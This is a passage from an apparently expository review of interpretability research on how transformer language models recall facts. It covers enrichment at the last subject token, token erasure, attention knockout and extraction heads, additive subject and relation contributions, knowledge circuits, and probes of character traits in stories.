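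A sum of this kind can't hold facts about particular people. Suppose that a linear read-out gives every name a basketball score, which is then the first name's contribution plus the surname's. It follows that

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

If the two basketball players on the left have high scores, at least one of the made-up people on the right must also have a high score. The model needs a nonlinear step to respond to "Michael" and "Jordan" together, and the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 provide it. So early attention in this model collects the name and stores no facts about the athlete.

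### Where reverse-engineering failed

The Google DeepMind team also wanted to know how individual neurons in those five MLP layers perform the lookup. In a later post, they conclude that they mostly failed, though they ruled out two simple hypotheses.

Under the first hypothesis, single neurons recognise name combinations in one step. A neuron that computes max(0, Michael + Jordan − 1), where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if not, is active only for the full name. It could then output every fact about Michael Jordan at once. Three results contradict this:

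- Cutting the connections between the MLP layers damaged performance, so the layers build on each other's results.
- The team took nine facts that the model had learned about Michael Jordan and measured how much each neuron mattered for each fact. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another. The only moderate correlation was between the year he entered the NBA draft and a year he played in the Olympics.
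- Many of the neurons that directly feed the sport read-out receive a combination that earlier layers have already computed.

For the last of these tests, the team compared a neuron's average activation over four groups of names:

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name, Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) + E(neither)

The excess is 0 for a neuron that only adds the two tokens and 1 for one that computes the combination above. For the median neuron, only about 23% of the excess came from the neuron's own nonlinearity. The team calls this experiment complex and dependent on many subjective choices, and puts limited weight on it.

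The second hypothesis was that the first few MLPs scramble each name into a nearly unique code, like a hash function, and later MLPs map these codes to sports. Pure scrambling would treat known and unknown names alike, but the MLP outputs were larger for known names. It would also make the sport unreadable until the lookup began, but the accuracy of a trained probe rose fairly smoothly across the layers. The MLPs still removed most of the additive structure, going 60–70% of the way to breaking the equation for Jordan and Duncan. This evidence doesn't rule out a partial version of the hypothesis, which the team found very hard to test.

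One neuron in layer 5 does distinguish baseball players from the other athletes, with an AUROC of 0.893. Replacing its output with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to unrelated text, such as "External" in the heading "External Links". The evidence that the lookup happens at the last name token in layers 2 to 6 is therefore much better than the evidence for how it works.

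### Token erasure

Enrichment adds information to the last token's state, but Feucht and colleagues found that information about the name's individual tokens becomes harder to read there. They trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the token at position t + i from the hidden state at position t, for i from −3 to 1. For example, a probe at "le" should output "Need" when i = −1 and "le" when i = 0. They trained a separate probe for every layer and offset on 428,000 tokens of general text.

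For Llama-2-7b, they tested the probes on 5,063 CounterFact prompts that the model answers correctly. At the last subject token, accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. It didn't drop this way at other tokens, including earlier tokens of the same names, such as "Star" in "Star Wars". The pattern also appeared for named entities in Wikipedia articles, so the short CounterFact templates can't be the cause. It also appeared at the last tokens of 80,606 ordinary words that the tokenizer splits, such as "northeastern", which becomes "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

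Feucht and colleagues call this effect token erasure and interpret it as a trace of the model replacing arbitrary fragments with a unit of meaning. To look for such units in running text, they gave each sequence of n tokens, from position p to position q, an erasure score:

score = [ d(q, 0) + Σ over t from p to q, and over i = −2 and −1, of s(t, i) d(t, i) ] / (1 + 2n)

Here d(t, i) is the drop between layers 1 and 9 in the probability that the probe at position t assigns to the true token at t + i. The sign s(t, i) is +1 if that token is inside the sequence and −1 if it is outside. If "Space" becomes unreadable at "le", the score of "Space Needle" rises, but the score of "Needle" alone falls because "Space" is outside that sequence. The highest-scoring sequences should therefore match the boundaries of whole names or words.

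The method extracted about 1,800 sequences from 500 Wikipedia articles for Llama-2-7b, and 44.9% of them were split words or named entities. It found less than 2% of the split words in the text. For Llama-3-8b, which has a vocabulary four times as large, it extracted about 900 sequences, and only 5% were split words or entities. Some of the rest were still plausible units, such as "gold medalists". Erasure thus appears clearly on average at the ends of names, but it is a weak test of whether a model treats a given sequence as one unit.

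"Erasure" may also be too strong a word, because the token information could remain in the state in a form that these probes can't read. Feucht and colleagues found that an imbalance in the probes' training data didn't seem to cause the effect, but a linear probe fitted to ordinary tokens could still miss information that is encoded differently at the ends of names.

### Does the state still identify the entity?

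Even if the name's tokens are no longer easy to read from the last token's state, the state may still specify which entity the text named. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested this by having models write out the name from that state alone. They took the hidden state at the last token of a name in a news text and inserted it into a fresh run of the same model in place of an embedding. A second vector, which they trained for each layer, prompted the model to produce the name. They left the model itself unchanged.

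The best models reproduced the exact name in up to 65% of cases, and middle layers worked best. For random three-token sequences, the same procedure with newly trained vectors reached only 9% on Phi-2, one of these models. So the last token doesn't simply store whatever came before it. How often a name occurs in training text mattered more than its length in tokens.

The 65% includes some easy cases, since 13% of the names are a single token and others are easy to guess from their ending. With Phi-2, the bare embedding of the last token was enough in 33% of cases, compared with 64% for the best middle layer. The 64% also underestimates how often the state identifies the entity, because the test counts "New York City" as wrong if the text had "NYC".

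This suggests how to reconcile the results with token erasure. A model can regenerate "Space Needle" from a state that identifies the tower, even if that state no longer holds "Space" and "Need" as separate, linearly readable tokens. For a rare name, the model has no such identity from which to regenerate the tokens. When Morand and colleagues also supplied the original text, Phi-2 produced the right name in 93% of cases, because it could use the state to find the name in the text and copy it. They conclude that the last token doesn't generally store the whole name, and that the earlier tokens remain useful as a source.

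Names were easier to recover from the average of all their tokens' states than from the last token's state alone. At the embedding layer, the averaged vector gave 51% exact matches, though averaging can lose the order of the tokens, and one reconstruction of "ITALY" came out as "YALIT". For attributes, averaging gave worse results than using the last token alone. A linear map from the last token's state to the state for a related entity found the right country for 74% of landmarks. The name may therefore be spread over several positions even when the attributes are concentrated at "le".

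### When the entity forms too late

If the knowledge needed for enrichment is stored in particular layers, an entity that the model identifies only above those layers should lack some of its attributes. Questions that combine two facts create this situation. To complete "The mayor of the city of the Space Needle is", the model must first get from the tower to Seattle and then from Seattle to its mayor. Seattle, the bridge entity, has no token of its own, so it can't start at the first layer and go through enrichment in the usual way.

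Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, examined such questions in six LLaMA and Pythia models. Their example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", with John Lennon as the bridge entity and Yoko Ono as the answer. To exclude shortcuts, they kept only questions that a model couldn't answer after they removed the song or the word "performer". For questions the model answered incorrectly, they also required that it could answer each half separately.

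Biran and colleagues looked for the bridge entity with Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into a second prompt, where a few examples lead the model to name and describe whatever the state encodes. At the last token of "Imagine", the model described the bridge entity, John Lennon, in 41–78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered the original prompt correctly. They used a generous criterion, counting a success if any of three samples at any insertion layer named him. The answer, Yoko Ono, typically appeared later, at the prediction position in the middle to upper layers.

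They report that the bridge entity generally appears in higher layers when the model fails. The average layer of its first appearance supports this only in part:

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 |

The delay is clear in LLaMA 3 8B, but two of the six models show the opposite order. Back-patching gives more direct evidence. Biran and colleagues took the state at the last token of "Imagine" from one layer and inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, so that it passed through the layers in between a second time. For 32–66% of the wrong answers, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. Because a success was counted if any pair worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs,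 some successes may be luck. In the LLaMA models, back-patching at the prediction position worked slightly more often than at "Imagine", which suggests that resolving the bridge entity too late isn't the only cause of failure.

Images pose a similar problem. Many vision-language models attach an image encoder to an existing language model, the backbone. The encoder's output vectors occupy input positions as token embeddings do, but they aren't the tokens of a name, so a photograph of the Space Needle doesn't provide the final token "le". In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to the same questions when a picture showed the entity and when the text named it. They used only pictures in which the model had identified the entity correctly. Of 14 models, 11 did worse with pictures. LLaVA-1.5-13B, for example, scored 28%, compared with 44% for its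 backbone.

Venhoff and colleagues looked for the layers responsible in five models. All the text backbones relied on early layers at the entity's tokens and later layers at the end of the prompt. When answering from pictures, three LLaVA-style models used only the later layers at the end of the prompt. Gemma-3-12B, which learned from images and text together, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had much more training on images than the LLaVA models, used both sets of layers. Linear probes could identify the pictured object in every layer of these two models, but only from the middle-to-late layers in the LLaVA models. The probes read an average over the question's tokens, so they show at which layer the object's identity becomes readable there, not when it first forms at the image positions.

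To test the explanation, Venhoff and colleagues gave the backbone the entity's name and copied its early MLP outputs into the LLaVA models. On average, this corrected 35% of the answers that the LLaVA model had gotten wrong and the backbone had gotten right. Copying the same outputs to random positions corrected 16%, and back-patching corrected 13%. Missing early MLP contributions therefore seem to explain part of the gap. But the copied outputs could also carry the entity's identity, so the test doesn't distinguish late recognition from failed lookup.

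A simpler remedy is to ask the model to reason in writing before it answers. The model can then write the entity's name and process it as text from the first layer. This raised LLaVA-1.5-13B from 28% to 37%, while its backbone gained one point. Pixtral-12B rose from 36% to 48%, passing its backbone's 45%. LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by a point, which Venhoff and colleagues attribute to less structured answers.

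## How attention heads carry an attribute to the prediction

By the middle layers, enrichment has added many attributes of the Space Needle to the state at "le". The model computes its answer at "downtown", so attention has to carry the city there. Extraction is the step in which the prediction position gets one attribute from the entity's position.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

A head's queries and keys determine where it reads, while its value and output matrices determine what it writes. Since the head applies these last two matrices one after the other, one can multiply them into a single matrix M. The output at position i is then

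output at i = Σ over j ≤ i of w(i, j) h(j) M

where h(j) is the state at position j in the layer below.

A toy example with two positions and two-number states shows how the jobs differ. Suppose the first number measures support for the token "Needle" and the second measures support for "Seattle". The state at "le" is (4, 1), which encodes the name strongly and the city weakly. The state at "downtown" is (1, 0), because an earlier head has copied the name there weakly. The head's matrix M has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 3).

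At "downtown", let the scaled match between query and key be 1.39 for "le" and 0 for "downtown" itself. The exponentials of these scores are about 4 and 1, so the softmax gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The rest is multiplication:

(4, 1) M = (0, 3)

(1, 0) M = (0, 0)

output = 0.8 × (0, 3) + 0.2 × (0, 0) = (0, 2.4)

Adding this to the stream at "downtown" gives (1, 2.4), which favours "Seattle". The output contains no information about the token "le" or the name that dominated the state at that token.

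A second head with the same attention weights, but with a matrix whose rows are (1, 0) and (0, 0), would write 0.8 × (4, 0) + 0.2 × (1, 0) = (3.4, 0), which is a copy of the name. The two heads' attention maps would look identical. In a real model, a head's value vectors have far fewer dimensions than the hidden states, so each head can pass on only a limited part of what it reads.

### Attention knockout

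Attention knockout tests whether a prediction depends on one position reading another. To stop "downtown" from reading "le", researchers set the query-key score for that pair to minus infinity, which makes the pair's attention weight zero after the softmax. The remaining weights grow to keep the sum at 1. In the toy example, the weight from "downtown" to itself would then be 1, and the head would write (0, 0).

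Geva and colleagues developed this method and applied it to the same prompts as in their enrichment experiments (1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J). In some runs they stopped the prediction position from reading any of the subject tokens, and in others from reading any of the remaining tokens, which express the relation (in the example, "is in downtown"). They did this in every head across a window of adjacent layers (nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J) and moved the window through the model.

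Blocking the subject tokens reduced the probability of the answer most in the middle to upper layers, by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens reduced it by at most 35–45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The prediction position therefore seems to receive information about the relation first and information about the subject later. This order was the same whether the subject came before or after the relation in the text. Similarly, in a gradient-based analysis, the relation's tokens mattered to the answer only in the first few layers, while the subject's tokens mattered until about two thirds of the way up.

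Blocking attention to the first token of a prompt usually lowers the answer's probability a lot, whichever token it is, so part of the drop in probability has nothing to do with facts. The next section covers these attention sinks. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the first token belongs to the subject, so blocking the subject also blocks the sink. When Geva and colleagues left the first position open, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the effect of blocking the other tokens fell from about 20% to under 5%. The two effects still peaked in the same order, so the order of the two transfers is better established than the size of either effect.

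To test which subject token matters, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the prediction position to all but one of them. GPT-2 XL usually kept its prediction when the last subject token was left unblocked. When only an earlier token was left unblocked, the answer typically lost 50–100% of its probability. This is the most direct evidence that the prediction position gets the information it uses from "le" rather than from "Space" or "Need".

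A knockout affects only direct reading within the chosen layers. Information about the tower could still reach "downtown" in layers before the blocked window, or travel from "le" to "is" and from there to "downtown". Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at once to limit this. The number of blocked layers also affected what they could detect, since blocking the relation's tokens in a single layer of GPT-2 XL made no clear difference.

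### How much comes from the last subject token alone

A drop in probability shows that some information crossed, but it could be the attribute itself or only the identity of the tower. Geva and colleagues therefore projected the output of each attention layer at the prediction position onto the vocabulary. In the notation used earlier, they took the highest-scoring token of

U a(N, l)

where N is the prediction position. If that token was the model's final answer, they counted an extraction event. The extraction rate is the share of prompts with such an event in at least one layer. The table gives this rate, in per cent, for different knockouts.

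| Positions that the prediction position can't read | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 76.7 |
| Last subject token | 37.7 | 41.1 |
| All subject tokens | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| All tokens outside the subject, including itself | 31.5 | 45.6 |
| All except the last subject token and itself | 44.4 | 34.8 |
| All except the last subject token | 23.5 | 31.3 |
| All except itself | 32.9 | 24.8 |
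| All except the first token | 0 | 0 |

In GPT-2 XL, blocking the last subject token lowers the rate by 30.5 points, and blocking the whole subject lowers it by 38.0. The last token alone thus accounts for about 80% of the drop in GPT-2 XL, and for about 73% in GPT-J. Blocking the earlier subject tokens as well lowers the rate by only another 7.5 points in GPT-2 XL and 13.3 in GPT-J.

However, attention still produced the answer for more than a third of the prompts when the subject's last token was blocked. Information already stored at the prediction position may be why. When that position can attend only to itself, the rate in GPT-2 XL is 32.9%, although the token "downtown" alone contains no information about the Space Needle. Information about the subject must already have reached that position, presumably in layers that the block didn't cover. The rate is zero when the prediction position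 can attend only to the first token, which can't receive information from the rest of the prompt because of the causal mask.

These drops can't be added up to give each position a share. In GPT-2 XL, blocking the subject causes a drop of 38.0 points, and blocking everything else causes a drop of 36.7. The sum is 74.7, more than the 68.2 points available, because many extractions need both kinds of information and so fail under either block. Redundancy can make the sum too low. If "le" and "is" both held the city, blocking either alone might cause no drop, and the two drops would sum to less than the drop from blocking both.

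The criterion behind these rates is also generous, because each layer is another chance to produce the answer. With attention intact, GPT-2 XL averaged 2.15 extracting layers per prompt, so extraction often happens more than once. MLP layers at the prediction position also produced the answer as their top token for 31.3% of the prompts, so attention is the main route but not the only one.

### Does a head copy the attribute or compute it?

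Attention changes the vector's top token as it carries information from "le" to "downtown". The answer's average rank was about 1,000 at "le", but it ranked first in the attention layer's output. If "Seattle" were already the top token at "le", a head could just copy the state to "downtown".

A fixed matrix can select the city from the state at "le" without storing any facts about the Space Needle, but the city must already be in that state. The first head in the toy example did this when it turned (4, 1) into (0, 3), discarding the name and amplifying the weak city component. The head that carries an athlete's sport in the Google DeepMind study is a clear example of selection.

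A head can also supply part of the fact. Suppose the first row of M is (0, 1) instead of (0, 0). The state (4, 1) then gives (0, 7). The 7 is the sum of 3 from the faint "Seattle" and 4 from an association between "Needle" and "Seattle" in the head's weights, so more than half of the support for the city was not encoded at "le".

Geva and colleagues looked for such associations by expressing each head's matrix in terms of tokens:

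G = U M Uᵀ

A row of G lists, for one input token, how strongly the head would promote every other token. G is computed with the models' token embeddings, which GPT-2 also uses to score its output. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head had the answer among its top ten tokens for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings involved 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. One head, for example, maps "iPod" to "Apple". Seven heads that each extracted the answer for at least 10% of the prompts contain hundreds of such pairs.

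The evidence that attention weights store facts is only suggestive. The test applies M to bare token embeddings, but during a run the head reads enriched states. Many of the mappings also don't amount to knowledge about a particular entity. One head promotes "Amsterdam" for the theologian Philippus van Limborch, but the input token responsible is "van", which would do the same for many Dutch names. Others link "Hiro" to "Japanese" or "stadt" to "Germany". The replacement test described earlier also indicates that the heads still depend on enrichment.

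### Recall as a sum of contributions

Geva and colleagues describe the prediction position as first receiving the information that the text calls for a city, then using it to query the subject for that city. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) gives the relation a different role. In its account, some components promote many attributes of the subject, others promote many answers that fit the relation, and the model predicts the right answer because both groups promote it.

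With invented numbers, the contributions to three candidate tokens might be:

| Source of support | Seattle | tower | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject ("The Space Needle") | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation ("is in downtown") | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Neither source alone is enough to predict "Seattle", because "Seattle" ties with "tower" in one row and with "Chicago" in the other. No component has to use the relation to choose among the tower's attributes.

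To test this, Chughtai and colleagues split each head's effect on the answer by the position it came from. A head's output is a sum over positions, and the step from the residual stream to token scores is linear apart from normalisation. The contribution of position j to the score of "Seattle" is therefore

w(i, j) h(j) M · u

where u is the row of U for "Seattle". In the toy example, with u = (0, 1), "le" contributes 2.4 and "downtown" contributes nothing.

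They applied this to 106 prompts covering ten relations in Pythia 2.8B. If the subject's tokens contributed on average more than ten times as much as the relation's tokens, they classed the head as a subject head. Relation heads show the reverse ratio, and mixed heads fall in between. Among the ten most important heads for each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed. Measured by their share of the answer's final score, subject heads supplied 18%, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and the MLPs at the prediction position 30%. (These shares leave out several components that lowered the score.)

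The model's wrong candidates fit the account well. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the top token is "France", followed by "Belgium", a country with no link to the tower, and "Paris", which is linked to the tower but isn't a country.

Subject heads also carry over unrequested attributes. For example, one still promotes "basketball" when given "Michael Jordan is from the country of". At the prediction position, the relation can change only these heads' queries, so any influence it has on them would show in where they attend. Chughtai and colleagues found only a few cases of such influence, all involving countries. One of these heads attends more to the subject when the requested attribute is a country or a city, so the Space Needle prompt could be an exception.

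Relation heads hardly depend on the subject. Swapping the outputs of the five most important ones between prompts about different athletes didn't reduce performance on average. For countries, the swap slightly weakened the right answer's lead over the other prompt's answer. The MLPs at the prediction position are similarly insensitive to the subject. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, their combined output most strongly promoted "Niger", the start of "Burkina Faso" and "Georgia".

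All four sources matter to the final prediction, but how much depends on the relation. Chughtai and colleagues removed the direct contribution of each source to the output and measured the rise in the model's loss:

| Source removed | "plays the sport of" | "is in the country of" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 17% | 250% |
| Relation heads | 254% | 710% |
| Mixed heads | 346% | 375% |
| MLPs | 483% | 207% |

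The researchers removed only direct contributions because later components often compensate when a component is deleted entirely, an effect called self-repair. Self-repair can also make a knockout understate how much the intact model relies on a position.

The sample is small, and Chughtai and colleagues wrote the prompts by hand and kept only facts that the model knew. They accept that the boundaries between types of head are somewhat arbitrary. They found similar heads in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, but the separation was less clean in the larger Pythia model. One relation head promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation's tokens. When they stopped those tokens from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for every athlete. The athlete's sport must therefore have reached the relation's tokens first.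 If the same happens with the Space Needle, some of the support for "Seattle" reaches "downtown" from "is" or "in", and blocking "le" in late layers would not remove it.

The additive account and the query account are hard to distinguish. An extraction event concerns the combined output of all heads in a layer, which could already be a sum of subject and relation contributions, and blocking the relation's tokens should lower the extraction rate on either account. In Pythia 2.8B, most subject heads carry the same attributes regardless of the relation in the prompt, which favours the additive account, at least for that model. The relation still seems to steer the heads in some cases, and both mechanisms can operate in the same model.

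### A gradual rise instead of one late step

In *Dissecting Recall*, the attribute reaches the prediction position in the upper layers. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, report a more gradual process in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large. They represent a model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output, with an edge wherever one component's output feeds another. They remove each edge e in turn and compute

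S(e) = log P(answer) − log P(answer without e)

If the loss is below a threshold, they delete the edge for good. What remains is the circuit for that kind of fact.

The circuits for GPT-2 Medium kept less than 10% of the graph. Run on their own, they placed the right answer among the top ten tokens for 73% of the facts used to build them, compared with 98% for the full model. On new facts, the averages were 47% for the circuits, 44% for the full model and zero for random circuits of the same size. On new facts about which country a landmark is in, the circuit scored 36% and the full model 16%. Yao and colleagues suggest that other components add noise in the full model. The gain also means that the circuit behaves differently from the full model, so it is a less reliable guide to what the model normally does.

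The main example is the prompt "The official language of France is", whose answer is "French". At the last token, the rank of "French" improved steadily through the early and middle layers, and it became the top token after the MLP in layer 17. Two of the heads that feed this MLP are in layer 14. One attends to the relation and writes tokens such as "language", while the other attends to "France" and writes a vector that already contains "French".

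The probability of "France" at the last token stays close to zero throughout, so Yao and colleagues reject the possibility that the second head moves only "France" and leaves the MLP to convert the country into its language. After layer 17, more heads of both types raise the probability of "French". The head that reads "France" also depends strongly on a relation head in layer 7, whose output includes the names of languages such as "Arabic". Yao and colleagues suggest that this earlier head may activate the later one, which would be an example of steering by the relation, but they haven't confirmed it.

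A steady improvement in rank is compatible with a late peak in attention knockout, because rank measures how far the answer has risen, while a knockout shows in which layers the model needs a transfer. Part of the rise may also come from the limits of vocabulary projection in early layers. In TinyLlama, a small model with a different architecture, the answer's rank instead improved in sharp steps at a few layers. The nodes of the graph are whole components rather than components at particular positions, so the circuit alone doesn't locate anything in the grid. The claims about position come from where its heads attend and from projecting states at two chosen tokens.

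Editing a model can change what an attention head writes without changing the head's role. In one example, a head in layer 15 attended to "controller" in the subject and wrote "controller". After a ROME edit to make the model answer "Intel", the same head wrote "Intel", because the edit had added this information at the subject's position. Extraction can go wrong even when the answer is available. For "The official currency of Malaysia is called", both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" had built up before layer 15, where another head then selected "Malaysian".

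### When the probe's evidence comes from another span

Most of these experiments use short templates in which one name is obviously the subject. Popovič and Färber (2026) used ordinary sentences instead in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*. They gave a model a sentence with both entities blanked out and asked it to write the completed text. They recorded what every attention head added at the position just before the second entity, then trained linear probes to identify the relation, such as "spouse" or "constellation", from these additions. They tested three LLaMA models and one Qwen model, with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

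With five candidate relations and five training examples of each, probes on the attention heads' full outputs identified the correct relation 90–91% of the time. When Popovič and Färber kept only what the heads had read from the last token of the first entity, accuracy fell to about 65%, compared with 20% for guessing. With one training example per relation, accuracy was 38–43% on the full outputs and 28–29% on the part read from that token.

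This doesn't contradict the evidence that attributes come from the last subject token, because the probes identify the relation, not the answer. On both the query account and the additive account, much of the information about the relation should come from other words. It is less obvious why probes on the entity's last token do better than chance, but the blanked sentence precedes the completed one in the prompt, so the model can already take the relation into account when it processes the name.

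The probes' performance also depended heavily on the relation. With 16 candidates, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99% for "constellation" in LLaMA 3.1 8B but only 41% for "spouse" and 40% for "part of". The probes were more precise for relations where their evidence came from a few heads than for those where it was spread over many. This is a correlation across 16 relations, and it describes the trained probes rather than the model.

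Because a linear probe's score is also a sum over heads and source positions, Popovič and Färber could trace each decision back to individual tokens. In two examples, the evidence came from a different span than the one the dataset marks as the subject. One is a sentence about Norse mythology that says Jörmungandr is also called the World Serpent and names his mother. The dataset marks "World Serpent" as the subject, but the probe relied more on "Jörmungandr", a reasonable alternative since both names refer to the same creature. Within that name, the probe apparently did not rely on the last token.

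The other sentence begins "Bourne's father Bob Bourne" and describes his Stanley Cup win as a centre. The dataset marks "Bob Bourne", but the probe's evidence pointed to the longer description of him as Bourne's father. The probe also chose the wrong relation, "sport" instead of the position he played. Popovič and Färber think such mismatches partly explain the low accuracy of probes restricted to the last entity token.

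Two examples can't show how common this is, and the attributions explain the probe's decision, not the model's computation. An attention knockout on both spans would show which one the model's prediction depends on. Until someone runs that test on ordinary text, an experiment that examines only the last token of the annotated name may miss information that the model uses from another mention of the same entity.

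## When a token's state holds information about something else

The word "Seattle" is not in the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", so the model has to supply the city from what it learned in training. Other facts come from the prompt itself. If a story introduces a character called Alice and describes her as tall, the model can get her height only from the story. Any token after the description could hold this information, because the causal mask lets all later tokens attend to the description.

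### Two characters at one full stop

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, looked for the tokens whose states hold information about something else. They built 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters for a story. Each description, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, has four sentences and implies one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. They ran the prompts through Qwen3-32B and recorded its hidden state in layer 45 of 64 at the full stop of each description sentence. They chose full stops because every description has four of them and preliminary analyses suggested that full stops encode current and past traits more robustly than random tokens do.

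An ordinary linear probe has one set of weights, so it can find a trait only if the encoding looks the same everywhere. Bogdan and Lindsey instead trained several linear classifiers together, which they call slots, and a router for each character that decides which slots to rely on. For character e and hidden state h, the predicted probabilities of the 15 traits are

p(e) = softmax( Σ over k of r(e, k) z(k) ), where z(k) = W(k) h

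Here z(k) contains slot k's scores for the traits, and r(e, k) is the router's weight for that slot. The training doesn't assign a role to any slot. At each full stop in the third character's description, for example, the probe has to predict the traits of the first three characters.

The probe recovered the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait with high accuracy. Accuracy was much lower for characters further back, except for the first one in the list, whose trait remained readable far into the prompt. One slot came to specialise in the current character and another in the previous one.

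Averaged over all characters and positions, accuracy was 29.7% with one slot, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four. Each prompt yields 144 pairs of a full stop and a character to predict, of which 32 concern the current character and 28 the previous one. A probe that predicted the current character perfectly and the rest at chance would score about 27%. Predicting the previous character perfectly too would raise that to about 46%. The first two slots therefore account for little more than these two characters. Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B showed a similar jump from one slot to two.

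The correlation between the two slots' weights is only 0.11, so the direction for "the current character is brave" is nearly unrelated to the one for "the previous character is brave". A probe trained only on characters' own tokens could therefore miss Alice's trait at Bob's full stops, even though the state there contains it.

### Which of the two encodings the model uses

To test whether the model uses these encodings, Bogdan and Lindsey switched to short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." They altered either Alice's own tokens or Bob's tokens, which hold a second encoding of Alice's trait.

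In one experiment, Alice was funny in the list, and the model had to say whether anyone in it was tall. When Bogdan and Lindsey replaced the states at Alice's tokens with states from a run in which she was tall, the model shifted towards "yes". Making the same replacement at Bob's tokens, which should then have encoded that the previous character was tall, had virtually no effect.

They then asked for the name of the tall character, using states from a list in which two characters had swapped traits. Again, only the characters' own tokens mattered. This second null result is weaker evidence than the first, because Alice's unaltered tokens still supplied the original answer and could have outweighed a contribution from Bob's. In the first experiment, no character in the list was tall, so even a small contribution from Bob's tokens should have raised the score of "yes".

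The model does use the second encoding for some questions, however. One question asked who came after Alice, and the answer was Bob. In an altered list, Alice had swapped places with a later character, Carol, so that David came after Alice. Replacing the states at the *following* characters' tokens (Bob's and David's) with states from a run on the altered list moved the model's answer from Bob towards David. Replacing only the keys had a larger effect than replacing only the values. This suggests that the prediction position attends to tokens that encode "the previous character is Alice" and then retrieves the name there, so the model uses Alice's encoding at Bob's tokens to locate Bob.

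Another experiment asked whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits. At the word "cool" in Bob's sentence, Bogdan and Lindsey added a direction for "the previous character is uncool" and subtracted the one for "the previous character is tall". The model became more likely to report a conflict if they changed the input to the MLP layers, but not if they changed only keys and values. The MLPs at Bob's token therefore seem to compare the two traits on the spot. (A swap of whole states would have been a poor test here, because it would also have carried over any conflict that the model had already detected.)

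Some sentences link one object to two people, which can require a single token's state to hold two relations. In one test, a model reads "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" and a matching sentence about drinks with the roles reversed, then has to say what each person prepares or consumes. Qwen3-32B barely beat chance, and several larger models also often failed, although most models were nearly perfect when four separate sentences stated the same facts. A model could reach 75% accuracy by linking only one of the two people to each object and guessing the other. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. The experiment tested only their answers, so it doesn't show whether they hold both relations at "food" or put one of them on the next token.

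The probes and the interventions also used different texts. The probes were run on long descriptions that only imply a trait, while the interventions used four-token sentences that name it. The null results therefore don't directly show that Qwen3-32B fails to use the encodings the probes found. Bogdan and Lindsey also replaced all four tokens of a sentence together, so their results don't show whether the model retrieves Alice's height from "tall" or from the full stop after it.

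### Tokens that help to copy a name without storing it

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, studied a simpler task, in which a model only has to repeat a name from the prompt. One of their five templates contains a statement that Einstein is my friend, followed by a request for my friend's name. They used 100 well-known names and Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. They call all tokens outside the name "context tokens".

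Their main method resembles attention knockout, but it removes a position's contribution after the softmax instead of before it. In the earlier toy example, knocking out "le" raises the attention weight from "downtown" to itself from 0.2 to 1. Removing the contribution after the softmax leaves that weight at 0.2, so any damage in that layer can't come from extra attention to the remaining tokens.

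Using a related method that gives the model access to the name only within a window of layers, He and colleagues found that copying happens in the second half of the model. A group of layers around layer 20 and another near the end contributed most.

They then stopped the context tokens from reading the name. Although the prediction position could still read it directly, almost half the time the model gave the right person in a different form, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the templates, it also often gave a wrong answer, such as "Mouse" instead of "Nobel" when asked which item in a list was a person's name.

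In those two templates, the cut had sharply reduced the prediction position's attention to the name in late layers. When He and colleagues restored that attention to its usual level, nearly all the answers referred to the right person again. So the context tokens help direct attention to the name. In the other three templates, attention barely changed, but the model often failed to reproduce the exact form of the name. The context tokens must contribute something else there, which the experiments don't identify.

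The reverse cut tests whether the context tokens store the name. He et al. let these tokens read the name but blocked the prediction position from reading it. If "is" or "friend" held "Einstein", the model could still have found it there, but nearly all its answers were wrong. The context tokens can be useful even with little access to the name. After the first cut, letting them read it in only two layers, such as layers 5 and 6, substantially improved exact copying.

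This differs from factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where attention still produced the right attribute for more than a third of the prompts when the prediction position couldn't attend to the last subject token. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but a copied name seems to depend more on its own tokens than a recalled attribute does.

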